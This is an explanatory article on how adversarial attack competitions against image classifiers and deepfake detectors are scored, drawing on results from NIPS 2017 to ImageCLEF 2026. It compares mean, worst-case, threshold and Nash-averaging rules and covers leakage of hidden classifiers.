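# Scoring rules for adversarial attack competitions: credit for fooling unseen classifiers, limits on visible change, and missing predictions

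## What an attack competition measures

In an adversarial attack competition, teams try to make machine-learning classifiers give wrong answers. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each input, for example "panda" to a photograph of a panda. The teams submit altered inputs, or programs that alter inputs, and the organisers test these on classifiers that the teams usually cannot see. In some contests, other teams supply defences, which are classifiers built to resist attack. The organisers rank the entries by a scoring rule. They have used quite different rules since 2017, and different rules can produce different winners from the same results.

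### Adversarial examples and access to the classifier

The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, define them as inputs deliberately optimised to make a model err, often through changes too slight for a person to notice. An input can be an adversarial example in their sense even if the classifier still gets it right. A hit occurs when one adversarial example makes one classifier err in the way the attacker wanted.

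*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the standard illustration. GoogLeNet, a neural network that labels photographs, correctly classifies a photograph of a panda with about 60% confidence. The attacker works out whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise the network's error, then shifts every value by the same tiny amount in that direction. A person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet now labels it a gibbon, with 99% confidence according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*.

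The effect is older than modern image recognition. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to work from 1988 and to two 2004 papers on fooling spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce such examples for neural networks, and the research literature grew quickly after that.

The panda attack was untargeted, meaning any wrong label would have counted as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label chosen in advance, such as "gibbon". This is much harder, especially against a classifier the attacker cannot inspect.

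How much the attacker can inspect matters at least as much as the attacker's goal. Computing the changes to the panda image requires knowledge of the network's inner workings, and an attacker who has it has white-box access. The main reason to study this case, given by NIST, is that it shows how well a system withstands the worst adversary it could face. Under black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the classifier is built, but may still be able to send it chosen inputs, called queries, and see the labels or confidence levels it returns. With enough queries, an attacker can search for a damaging change by trial and error, or train a copy of the classifier and develop the attack on the copy.

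An attacker who cannot query the target classifier, the one the organisers use to score the attack, usually prepares the example on a surrogate, a classifier the attacker does have, and hopes that it also fools the target. If it does, the example has transferred. Kurakin and colleagues say that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two classifiers, the data and other factors. Attackers can improve their chances by preparing an example against several surrogates at once, since a picture that fools all of them is more likely to fool another classifier.

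### Why researchers hold competitions

An ordinary classifier is simple to test by counting its errors on held-out labelled data of the same kind as the training data. Kurakin and colleagues argue that this method fails when an adversary picks the inputs, because nobody can predict what the adversary will send. A defence can be tested against every known attack and still fail against a new one that works in a way the researcher did not foresee. Tests of new attacks are also hard to interpret, because an attack that beats a defence in its inventor's own experiment may be strong, or the inventor may have implemented the defence badly.

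The history of the field supports them. NIST describes a pattern in which researchers published defences they had tested against relatively weak adversaries, and stronger attacks then broke those defences.

In an attack competition, some teams build defences, other independent teams build attacks against them, and both sides have something to win. Kurakin and colleagues would prefer a mathematical proof that a defence is sound, but deep neural networks are hard to analyse in theory. They argue that a competition at least simulates a real attack much better than a test by the defence's own author.

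A defence's score in an attack competition depends on who entered and what the rules let them do. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), which Kurakin co-wrote, makes this criticism of the competition he and others ran in 2017. Attackers in that competition could not query the defences, so they had to devise generic examples that would work on as many classifiers as possible. Resisting generic examples is much simpler than resisting an attacker who can adapt to one particular classifier. The paper compares the problem to cryptography, where people trust a cipher after it has survived attempts to break that specific cipher.

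The ban on queries did help expose defences that rely on gradient masking. These defences spoil the calculation that tells an attacker which way to shift each pixel, but leave the classifier's actual mistakes mostly unchanged. They can look strong under white-box attack but, as Kurakin and colleagues point out, they do badly against transferred examples, because the attacker does the calculation on a surrogate instead. For some other defences, a contest without queries is an easier test. In either case, the score measures how a defence fared against the attacks entered, with the access those attackers had, and doesn't guarantee how it would fare against others.

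### One evaluation run, step by step

The 2017 competition is the best example of how these contests work, because Kurakin and colleagues published a full description of it. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised it for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. It had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams in all three tracks submitted programs, which the organisers ran themselves.

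The organisers wanted a task for which good classifiers already existed, so that teams could concentrate on the adversarial part, and images that no team could have tuned a program to. They therefore collected new photographs that fitted the categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. They labelled the photographs with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave teams 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final. Three optional trial rounds in August and September, scored on the development images, let teams see how their programs were doing before the 1 October deadline.

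The organisers received 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences for the final round. Brendel and colleagues count 153, 107 and 187 people behind these entries, respectively, though a person could enter more than one track.

1. The evaluation software split the 5,000 secret images into batches of 100 and drew at random, for each batch, the largest change that an attack might make to any pixel value.
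2. Every attack received every batch, together with the limit for that batch. Targeted attacks also received the wrong label that they had to produce for each image. Each attack had 500 seconds per batch to return its altered images.
3. The software clipped any altered image that went beyond the limit and stored the result.
4. Every defence then received every stored image from every attack, and returned a label for each.
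5. The software compared the labels with the true ones, and for targeted attacks with the chosen ones, and computed the scores.

The attacks ran independently of one another, as did the defences, so the organisers could spread the work over 100 virtual machines. The full workload would have been 780,000 altered images from the 156 attacks and about 83 million labels from the 107 defences, but some programs failed on part of the data. Judging by the published raw scores, 145 attacks and 105 defences served as opponents in the final scoring.

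Each attack made a single altered version of each photograph, and that version was tested against all the defences. If a contest lets attacks query the classifiers, an attack can make a different version for each one, so fooling one classifier is little evidence that the same picture would fool another.

### From a table of labels to a score

The run produces a very large table indexed by attack, classifier and image. Each cell holds the label that defence *d* gives to image *k* after attack *a* has altered it, which Kurakin and colleagues write as *d*(*a*(*I*ₖ)). The small invented example below has two untargeted attacks, three defences and three images.

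| Attack | True label of the image | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | panda | gibbon | gibbon | panda |
| A | teapot | vase | vase | teapot |
| A | school bus | tram | school bus | school bus |
| B | panda | panda | badger | panda |
| B | teapot | jug | teapot | teapot |
| B | school bus | school bus | no label | tram |

A scoring rule turns this table into one number per entry, using an attack's rows to compute its score and a defence's column to compute its score. The organisers have to make several choices about how to turn the cells into a score, and even this small example shows that each choice matters.

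The scoring rules must define a hit. In an untargeted contest, any wrong label counts, so "badger" for the panda scores the same as "gibbon". If the task had been to produce "gibbon", attack B would get no credit for "badger".

A scoring rule must define how hits combine into a score. If each hit earns a point, Attack A wins with five hits to Attack B's three. But A never fooled Defence 3, while B fooled every defence once, so B ranks first if each attack is scored only on the defence it fooled least often.

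The organisers must decide which classifiers to hide. If the team behind attack A had Defence 1 on its own computers all along, the attack's three hits in that column would be some evidence of skill against a known classifier, but very little evidence of transfer to unseen ones.

Organisers must decide how much an attack may change an image. If an attack alters a picture of a teapot until it looks like a vase, then "vase" is the correct answer and the defences made no mistake. Without some check on the change, an attacker could submit a photograph of something else. Organisers can cap the change, make its size part of the score, or ask people to look at the pictures.

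The scoring rules must also set a score for a missing output, such as the blank that Defence 2 returned for the school bus. Counting it as a hit gives attack B a fourth point, perhaps just for crashing someone else's program. Counting it as a correct answer would reward a defence for breaking down. A classifier may also decline to answer on purpose, which may deserve a different score from a crash.

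### The competitions

Eight competitions, held or announced between 2017 and 2026, supply most of the evidence on how these choices work out.

- NIPS 2017 set programs that alter photographs against defences that the attackers could neither see nor query.
- The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which Brendel and colleagues organised as a follow-up, let an attack query each classifier up to 1,000 times per image and scored it by how small a change it needed.
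- For the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed that attackers with full access to a defence could submit any picture that was plainly a bird or plainly a bicycle, while the defence could decline to answer.
- FEVER 2.0 took the format to text, and Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The FEVER2.0 Shared Task*, report on five adversaries who wrote test cases to mislead eight systems for checking claims against Wikipedia.
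- The CVPR 2021 ImageNet contest, at a computer-vision conference, permitted large and visible changes, and its organisers, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, had people score the altered images in the last stage.
- AADD-2025 asked teams to alter deepfakes, which are synthetic images that can pass for genuine ones, until detectors accepted them as real; thirteen teams took part, according to Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, and the organisers at the University of Catania's IPLab released two of the four detectors and hid the other two.
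- AADD-2026 repeated the task with 1,600 deepfakes, and under the rules in IPLab's *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* each altered image went through random compression and other processing of the kind social media sites apply before the detectors saw it.
- The ImageCLEF 2026 Deepfake task differs from the others in that teams generated new fake pictures or recordings of given people instead of altering supplied ones, but it belongs here because the organisers scored those fakes partly on detectors that other participants entered after the deadline for the fakes had passed.

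## Adding up credit over several classifiers

In the 2017 competition an attack earned one point for each hit, and the organisers divided its total by the number of points on offer. The result is the mean score, the share of hits over all pairs of image and defence. Kurakin and colleagues give this formula for an untargeted attack *a*:

score(*a*) = (1 / (|*D*| × *N*)) × Σ [ *d*(*a*(*I*ₖ)) ≠ *TrueLabel*ₖ ]

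Here |*D*| is the number of defences and *N* the number of images, and the sum runs over every defence *d* and every image *k*. The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false. For a targeted attack, the statement becomes *d*(*a*(*I*ₖ, *TargetLabel*ₖ)) = *TargetLabel*ₖ. With 105 defences and 5,000 images, a perfect attack would have scored 525,000 points.

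After the competition the organisers also computed a worst-case score for each untargeted attack. They took its hit rate against each defence separately and kept the lowest:

worst-case score(*a*) = the minimum over *d* of (1 / *N*) × Σₖ [ *d*(*a*(*I*ₖ)) ≠ *TrueLabel*ₖ ]

These worst-case scores played no part in the ranking.

### Mean and worst case in the 2017 results

The table shows the five best attacks in each track and the best of the simple attacks that the organisers supplied as baselines. The untargeted baseline is the one-step method from the panda example.

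| Track | Rank | Team | Mean score | Hits out of 525,000 | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1 | TSAIL | 0.782 | 410,363 | 0.136 |
| Untargeted | 2 | Sangxia | 0.777 | 407,849 | 0.341 |
| Untargeted | 3 | Stanford & Suns | 0.774 | 406,363 | 0.272 |
| Untargeted | 4 | iwiwi | 0.769 | 403,715 | 0.135 |
| Untargeted | 5 | toshi_k | 0.756 | 396,689 | 0.332 |
| Untargeted | 44 | Baseline | 0.346 | 181,860 | 0.017 |
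| Targeted | 1 | TSAIL | 0.402 | 211,161 | 0 |
| Targeted | 2 | Sangxia | 0.369 | 193,606 | 0 |
| Targeted | 3 | FatFingers | 0.368 | 193,215 | 0 |
| Targeted | 4 | Anil Thomas | 0.365 | 191,390 | 0 |
| Targeted | 5 | WNP | 0.348 | 182,666 | 0 |
| Targeted | 24 | Baseline | 0.200 | 104,881 | 0 |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won both tracks. In the untargeted track, it beat Sangxia Huang, who competed under his first name, by 2,514 hits, or about half a percentage point. Huang had the higher worst-case score, by a margin some forty times as large in percentage points. His attack fooled each defence on at least 1,706 of the 5,000 photographs, the highest minimum of any entry, while TSAIL's minimum was 682. Ranking by worst case would have put Huang first and TSAIL fourth among these five. That ranking applies only to the attacks as submitted, because the teams were competing on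 the mean and some would presumably have built different attacks if the minimum had decided the prizes.

The half-point lead is also less certain than it would be with 525,000 independent results, because there were only 5,000 photographs and hits on the same photograph tend to be correlated. At the extreme, if each altered photograph fooled either every defence or none, a mean score of 0.78 would have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The real error is smaller, but another 5,000 photographs might well have produced a different winner. Sampling error can't account for a twenty-point gap in worst-case scores.

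The minimum score couldn't rank attacks in the targeted track because it was zero for all of them. Each attack faced at least one defence that it never pushed to the chosen label. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to targeted attacks being much weaker, and the teams' own reports support that explanation. FatFingers tested targeted attacks built on one network against other networks and found hit rates close to zero. TSAIL saw no transfer, so it attacked several well-known public networks directly. Its mean of 0.402 therefore probably comes mostly from defences closely related to those networks.

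An attack's minimum score across the classifiers can also drop for a reason unrelated to the attack. If a broken defence labels every picture "tram", every attack in an untargeted contest fools it almost every time, so it raises all the means equally and never sets a minimum. In a targeted contest, it gives the chosen label only when that label is "tram", so every attack's minimum drops to about zero.

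### Convex and concave credit

The 2017 formula can give very different attacks the same mean score of 50%. Suppose there are four target classifiers. Attack X fools all four on half the images and none on the other half, while attack Y fools exactly two of the four on every image.

Organisers can separate them by changing how many points each altered picture earns. If a picture fools a share *s* of the classifiers, the mean gives it *s* points, so each extra classifier is worth the same. Giving it *s*² points instead makes credit convex, meaning that each extra classifier fooled by the same picture is worth more than the one before. X still scores 50%, but each of Y's pictures now earns a quarter of a point, so Y scores 25%. Giving it √*s* points makes credit concave, meaning that each extra classifier is worth less than the one before, and Y wins by 71% to 50%.

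The organisers could do this more bluntly with a threshold, reporting the share of images that fool at least *k* classifiers. Setting *k* to 1 is the extreme of concave credit, since fooling more than one classifier earns nothing extra. The convex extreme is to set *k* to the number of classifiers, so that an image earns credit only if it fools all of them.

The minimum and the median instead use only the attack's hit rate on each classifier, not which hits fell on the same picture. Y's result therefore depends on whether it always fools the same two classifiers or a pair that varies evenly from picture to picture.

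| Rule | X | Y, always the same pair | Y, pairs varying evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Minimum over classifiers | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Median over classifiers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At least one classifier | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| At least three classifiers | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All four classifiers | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Squared share | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Square root of share | 50% | 71% | 71% |

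The last column shows why a high worst-case score is weaker evidence than it looks. Y's worst case is 50%, but none of its pictures fools more than two classifiers. Similarly, Huang's 34% doesn't mean that any one of his pictures fooled all 105 defences.

### Which threat each rule fits

The mean is the expected score for an attacker who sends one picture to one classifier drawn at random from the test set. Someone who posts a doctored photograph to a forum without knowing which of several moderation programs it runs is in roughly that position. The mean predicts their result well only if the test set contains those programs in about the proportions in which people use them.

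All-or-nothing credit suits a site that runs several detectors and rejects an upload if any of them flags it. If the site takes a majority vote instead, a threshold fits better. With five deepfake detectors that output only "real" or "fake", the attacker has to fool three. With five classifiers that choose among ImageNet's thousand labels, a threshold of three only approximates the vote, since three fooled classifiers may give three different wrong labels and leave the correct label with the most votes.

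Concave credit fits an attacker who can post the same picture to many sites and needs it to get past the classifier on at least one of them. A spammer, for example, gains something from a second success, but less than from the first.

Scoring an attack by its minimum credit over the classifiers makes sense when the defender can choose among them and will choose the one that copes best with the attack. An attack with a high minimum does well against every classifier the defender could choose. But each attack's score depends on a single classifier, so improvements against the other 104 do not raise it.

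The median over classifiers measures how well an attack does against a typical classifier. Its main advantage is stability, since one unusual classifier barely changes it. But an attacker can give up on nearly half the classifiers without lowering the score, and it is hard to think of a real attacker who would be indifferent to that many failures. The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge used a median, but of distances rather than hit rates.

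Weighting classifiers by difficulty makes sense if people tend to adopt the ones that resist attack best, because an attack that beats only weak defences then threatens very few people. In 2017, a third party tried this unofficially by re-scoring the results with a method modelled on PageRank, Google's system for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from important pages. The team iwiwi, fourth on the mean, came first. The team takes this as a sign that its attack was especially effective against strong defences. That may be true, but its worst-case score of 0.135 was the lowest of the top five, so at least one defence stopped the attack nearly seven times out of eight.

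A simpler scheme divides each attack's hit rate on a classifier by the average hit rate of all attacks on that classifier. AgentBench, a test suite for language models, weights its tasks this way, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023). A classifier that attacks fool 10% of the time on average would count five times as much as one that they fool 50% of the time. However, the weights depend on which attacks are entered, and a classifier that only one attack fools, and only once, would get a very large weight.

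### Near-identical classifiers

Every rule that averages over classifiers depends on which classifiers are in the set and how many are nearly the same. For example, say attack A fools a weak classifier on 90% of images and a strong one on 10%, while attack B fools them on 60% and 50%. B has the higher mean, 55% to 50%. Adding two more copies of the weak classifier raises A's mean to 70% and B's to only 57.5%, so A wins, although neither attack has changed and the copies add no new information.

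Near-copies can also change a ranking. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three competitors average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a fourth task, a minor variant of the third, changes their averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

Some of the defences in 2017 were bound to be related, because teams could build on good public classifiers. The team iyswim put random resizing and padding in front of a public network already trained to resist attacks. The organisers' best baseline defence was the same kind of network without those additions. The team erko smoothed its images and passed them to a group of public networks trained in similar ways. Kurakin and colleagues don't say how many of the 105 defences were related in this way, so readers can't tell from the published tables how much the mean scores depend on related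 defences.

Duplicates also change what attackers work on. In the example with three copies, an extra percentage point against the weak classifier adds 0.75 points to an attack's score, compared with 0.25 for the strong one. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated the same incentive for language models in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They repeatedly added models chosen to score well on average over a fixed set of prompts, and over 32 trials the models came to specialise in the skills over-represented in those prompts.

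Entrants can also manipulate the mean when they supply the classifiers. A team could enter a defence that its own attack fools on every image and a rival's attack never fools. Adding one such defence to the 105 would shift the gap between the two attacks by 1/106, or 0.9 percentage points, about twice the margin between first and second place. Kurakin and colleagues report no case of this.

Dividing by average difficulty helps a little. In the A and B example, B stays narrowly ahead with three copies of the weak classifier, but A takes the lead when a fourth is added.

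The obvious remedy is to find near-duplicate classifiers and merge them. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find them. The method prepares adversarial examples on each of two classifiers and measures how often they fool the other. The more often they do, the more alike the two classifiers are. Applied to 69 ImageNet classifiers, the method gave ten clusters, one of which contained twelve networks, most of them variants of ResNet. An organiser could average hit rates within each cluster and then across clusters, so that those twelve networks count as one. The organiser would still have to choose the number of clusters. Hwang and colleagues also warn that their measure assumes a near-perfect attack, which may not hold for networks trained to resist attacks, the kind entrants tend to submit.

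Organisers can't skip the measurement and merge classifiers just because they share a design and training data, since an attack that fools one may fail on another. In *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) trained six network designs to detect edited images, using the same data but varying the list of possible answers. One version had only "unaltered" and "manipulated", another named the type of edit, and a third also gave its settings. A standard gradient attack on the two-answer versions succeeded 87% of the time on average. The same altered images had a success rate of zero against the versions with longer lists, for all six designs.

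### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed Nash averaging, a general evaluation method that handles exact duplicates without anyone having to find them. Applied to attacks and classifiers, it works as follows.

1. Make a table of hit rates, with a row for each attack and a column for each classifier.
2. Treat the table as a game. One player picks a mixture of attacks and wants a high hit rate. The other picks a mixture of classifiers and wants a low one.
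3. Find a pair of mixtures from which neither player could do better by switching alone. This is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Score each attack by its average hit rate, using the equilibrium weights on the classifiers.

Copying a classifier gives the second player no new option, so the equilibrium stays the same and the copies share the weight the original would have had. In the example, the strong classifier is the better choice against both A and B, so it gets all the weight. A scores 10% and B scores 50%, however many copies of the weak classifier there are.

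However, a small change in the results can make the weights jump. Suppose B fooled the weak classifier on 51% of images instead of 60%. The strong classifier would still be the better choice against both attacks, so the scores would stay at 10% and 50%. If B fooled the weak classifier on only 49%, that classifier would become the better choice against B. The equilibrium would then put 49% of the weight on the weak classifier, and both attacks would score 49.5%. A's score would rise by almost forty points because B did slightly worse on one classifier. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump like this when the data change slightly.

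The tie is also typical, since all the attacks that the first player uses in equilibrium must have the same score. Lanctot and colleagues ran Nash averaging on eight game-playing programs and 54 Atari games. Four programs tied for first place, and only four of the games received any weight. When they added the scores of a human and of a program that played at random, they got a different four-way tie, and only one of the original four games still had any weight. Such a result would be of little use to a competition that awards a first prize, and entrants would reasonably object that most of the evaluation had not counted.

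Lanctot and colleagues object that the method needs comparable scores on every task, which is a problem for Atari games but not for hit rates, which all run from 0 to 1. The user's loss of control over the weights is more serious. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that the user may have good reason to disagree with them. If three quarters of real sites run the weak classifier, then A's 70% is the correct forecast, the three copies belong in the test, and a method that cancels them gives the wrong result. Nash averaging also assumes a hostile choice of classifiers, so a single classifier that no attack ever fools takes all the weight and every attack scores zero.

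The guarantee covers exact copies, but competition entries are more often near-copies. Liu and colleagues have since proposed a different way of choosing the equilibrium that treats similar options as partly redundant. *Deviation Ratings*, another 2025 paper, describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery and generalisation of maximal lotteries, an older voting method.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer voting methods. In an attack competition, each classifier would rank the attacks by hit rate, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. Some rules resist clones. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out, for instance, that Ranked Pairs keeps the same winner when clones join the contest. But those clones are extra candidates, which here means extra attacks, and an extra attack doesn't affect another attack's mean score anyway. Duplicate classifiers are extra voters, so this resistance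 doesn't cover them. Three copies of the weak classifier would outvote the strong one three to one and elect A. Lanctot and colleagues deliberately leave that problem alone because they want evaluators to be able to weight some tasks more than others.

For a competition, merging near-duplicate classifiers by a published rule seems better than Nash averaging. The rule is cruder, but entrants can understand it, and one rival's result can't change the weights.

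### Credit for errors on unaltered images

An attack that returned every photograph unchanged would still have scored above zero in the 2017 untargeted track, because the formula does not depend on how a defence labels the original. A defence that mislabels 5% of the originals therefore gives this attack credit for 5% of the images. In a targeted contest, the same attack scores close to zero, because it gets credit only when a classifier happens to mislabel the original as the target class.

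The free credit in 2017 was probably small, because the organisers had used a classifier to help label the photographs, which tends to leave pictures that ordinary classifiers get right. All attacks also receive roughly the same free credit, so it has little effect on the ranking. It matters more when someone reads the score as a success rate, especially for weak attacks. If the defences mislabelled 5% of the original images and no attack ever corrected such an error, TSAIL's 78.2% would correspond to success on 77.1% of the images the defences had originally labelled correctly, and the baseline's 34.6% would fall to 31.2%.

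The usual correction is to score an attack on a classifier only over the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. An attack that does nothing then scores zero. Huang did something similar in his own tests, using 18,000 ImageNet images that the Inception V3 network labelled correctly. He checked only that network, so his success rates on the others, such as 92% on Inception V4 and 58% on the most resistant one, may include some errors that his attack didn't cause.

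Hit rates on different classifiers are not comparable if each classifier has its own set of eligible images. Suppose classifier P labels 95 of 100 original images correctly and classifier Q labels 60 correctly. An attack then fools P on 57 of those 95 and Q on 30 of those 60. The hit rates are 60% and 50%, so Q looks harder to fool, but P still labels 38 images correctly after the attack and Q only 30. Q's eligible images are also likely to be the easier ones, since it had already failed on the rest. The hit rates measure how often the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one, and are a poor guide to which classifier to use.

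Organisers must also decide how to combine the two rates. Averaging them gives the attack 55%. Pooling the eligible images gives 87 hits out of 155, or 56%, because the more accurate classifier then counts for more.

Scores become comparable again if the organisers use only images that every classifier gets right, but this can leave very few images. If 105 classifiers each mislabelled 5% of the images independently, about 23 of 5,000 images would remain. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same images, so more would remain, but one very inaccurate classifier could still empty the set. Hwang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only two classifiers at a time, on images that both got right, and by choosing networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%. Organisers who pick the target classifiers themselves can do the same. Those who use entrants' classifiers can at least require a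 minimum accuracy on unaltered images before a defence counts towards anyone's score.

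## Keeping the classifiers unseen

Organisers have hidden the target classifiers to different degrees since 2017, and attackers could learn something about them every time.

### What attackers can learn

In the 2017 competition, attackers had no access to the defences, but they could guess that many would build on public networks. TSAIL prepared its untargeted examples on eight such networks, four of which already had some training against attacks. One of those four appears to be the network that the organisers used as their best baseline defence. Attackers could download that network, so it was not truly unseen. Kurakin and colleagues report that this baseline labelled 77% of altered images correctly on average, but only 1.9% against the attack it handled worst.

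Organisers can also release some of the target classifiers and hide the rest. Attackers then have white-box access to the released ones, so a single mean score combines white-box success with transfer to unseen classifiers. With two released and two hidden classifiers, as in AADD-2025, an attack that always fools the released pair but never the hidden pair has a mean score of 50%. Measuring transfer requires the score on the hidden pair alone.

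Queries give the attacker much more information, even when each one returns only a label, as in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Kurakin and colleagues point out that the queries needn't be natural photographs, so an attacker can choose inputs that reveal exactly where the classifier switches from one label to another. Training a copy of the classifier on the answers takes a lot of effort at the start but little for each later example, so searching directly for a damaging change is worthwhile mainly when the attacker needs only a few examples. The 2018 organisers planned to run each attack in an isolated environment where it could communicate only with the classifier it was attacking. The attack could use the classifier's answers while it ran, but its team should have seen only a score.

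The strictest arrangement is to build the classifiers after the attacks have been submitted. In the ImageCLEF 2026 Deepfake task, the deadline for the fakes was 3 April, and the detection task ran from 7 April to 7 May. Attackers can't query or copy a detector that doesn't exist yet, though they can still guess which published detectors other teams will start from.

### Leaderboards and repeated submissions

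Teams can use a leaderboard to query the hidden classifiers slowly. Suppose a contest scores 1,000 images against four hidden classifiers and publishes the mean score to several decimal places. A team that changes one image and resubmits can work out how many more classifiers the new version fools, because each one adds 0.025 percentage points. Rounding scores to whole percentage points would mostly prevent this, since an image would have to fool a classifier in 40 more cases to raise the score by one point. Rounding wouldn't hide larger changes, though. If a team prepares all its images on one network design and its score jumps by twenty points, at least one of the four classifiers probably has a similar design.

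Teams that submit often also benefit from luck. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of an attack on 200 images and one classifier, and every version has a true hit rate of 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 100 measured rates would on average be almost 9 points above the true rate. Versions of the same attack tend to succeed on the same images, so the real effect would be smaller.

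The 2018 contest came close to those numbers. Its rules allowed each team one submission per track every 24 hours for four months, and the organisers scored every submission on the same 200 validation images. They scored attacks by distance instead of hit rate, but choosing the best of many scores rewards luck in the same way. To limit this, Brendel and colleagues planned to choose the leading entries at intervals, using a new set of 200 secret images each time, and to decide the final on 500 images that no earlier round had used. The 2017 organisers gave much less feedback, with only three trial rounds before the final. Entries improved relative to the baselines from round to round, perhaps because teams were learning about their opponents or perhaps because they were building better attacks.

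Testing attacks on new images removes the advantage of having tuned them to particular images, but only new classifiers would correct for tuning to particular classifiers. In 2018, every new attack faced the same five leading classifiers until the next selection round, so an attack could reach the final already adapted to some of the classifiers it would face there.

Each team should also have to name one final entry before anyone scores it. If organisers score several entries on the secret data and count the best, the result will partly reflect luck.

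### How ImageCLEF 2026 scored the fakes

In the image track, each team had to produce 1,002 face images of 335 real people, with the eyes, mouth and other facial landmarks in prescribed positions. In the audio track, each team had to produce 480 spoken sentences in the voices of 16 speakers. The organisers measured the quality of the fakes and their evasion rate, the share that detectors labelled real. They tested evasion first with their own detectors and then with those that other teams built for the detection task.

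ImageCLEF's task description does not give the weights. They appear in two papers by the team Go-To-Germany, Kim, Kim and Woo's *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) on images and the same authors' *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) on audio:

overall = quality × (0.7 × evasion of participants' detectors + 0.3 × evasion of organisers' detectors)

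The table gives the results for the first four of the eleven image entries and for MarsadLab, which came ninth.

| Team | Quality | Evasion, participants | Evasion, organisers | Evasion, combined | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brihadaranyaka | 0.7056 | 0.5603 | 0.7541 | 0.6185 | 0.4364 |
| Go-To-Germany | 0.6188 | 0.5762 | 0.9019 | 0.6739 | 0.4170 |
| Chaboom | 0.3823 | 0.5657 | 0.8478 | 0.6503 | 0.2486 |
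| ryu-tae-ung | 0.4672 | 0.3885 | 0.7330 | 0.4918 | 0.2298 |
| MarsadLab | 0.5631 | 0.0000 | 0.5722 | 0.1717 | 0.0967 |

The figures fit the formula. For Go-To-Germany, 0.7 × 0.5762 + 0.3 × 0.9019 = 0.6739, and multiplying by 0.6188 gives 0.4170.

Brihadaranyaka won although both groups of detectors caught more of its fakes than of Go-To-Germany's. The formula multiplies evasion by quality, and Brihadaranyaka's combined evasion was 8% lower but its quality was 14% higher. The difference in quality came from how much the faces looked like the right people. The organisers measured this similarity with a face-recognition network and converted it to a score that rises from 0 at a similarity of 0.4 to 1 at 0.7. Brihadaranyaka's average similarity of 0.62 scored 0.75, while Go-To-Germany's 0.54 scored 0.46. Go-To-Germany placed the facial landmarks more accurately, but this made up only part of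 the difference. Chaboom also evaded more detectors than the winner, but its similarity of 0.17 scored 0, so it lost half of the available quality score.

The weights on the two groups of detectors also determined who came first. The organisers gave most of the credit for fooling the participants' detectors, which came later, and the top three teams were within two points of each other on these. On the organisers' own detectors, Go-To-Germany led Brihadaranyaka by fifteen points. Go-To-Germany would have drawn level if the organisers' detectors had carried a weight of about 0.6, and would have won by 0.498 to 0.491 if the two weights had been swapped.

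MarsadLab's zero seems more likely to come from an excluded entry or a processing error than from a real measurement, though ImageCLEF does not explain it. One of the participants' detectors labelled 94% of all participants' fakes as real, and the organisers' detectors labelled more than half of MarsadLab's as real.

### Why surrogates misled the attackers

Go-To-Germany's images evaded other teams' detectors only 57.6% of the time, though the team had reason to expect a better result. It had altered each image to fool twelve detectors at once, changing no pixel value by more than 2/255 of the full range. It then tested the images on five other detectors, or groups of related detectors, that it had kept out of the main attack, and found evasion rates from 89% to 100%. The evasion rate on the organisers' detectors was similar, at 90%.

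In the image paper, Kim and colleagues suggest that the organisers' detectors probably had designs related to the twelve surrogates, while the other teams' detectors were less familiar. This is plausible but still a guess, because the organisers did not disclose their detectors. The held-out tests may also have been too easy. The team reports that an extra round of optimisation recovered 31 images for two detectors, including UCF, which is on its held-out list. A detector also counts as evaded even if it would have missed the fake without an attack.

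Cropping is another likely cause, because some detectors cut out the face before analysing it, which breaks up a pattern of changes that the attacker computed for the whole image. Kim and colleagues couldn't find changes within their limit that worked on both the whole image and the cropped face. A team that tests only on whole-image detectors will therefore overestimate how well its fakes transfer.

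The team's audio entries are an even clearer case of misleading surrogates. In March it submitted recordings with a little artificial reverberation. It later built six simple detectors, and tests on them suggested that reverberation was useless, so it turned to a more elaborate entry that combined several speech generators and selected the best files. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of real from fake, the detectors scored 0.868 on the reverberated entry and 0.659 on the elaborate one, but the reverberated entry did better in the official results.

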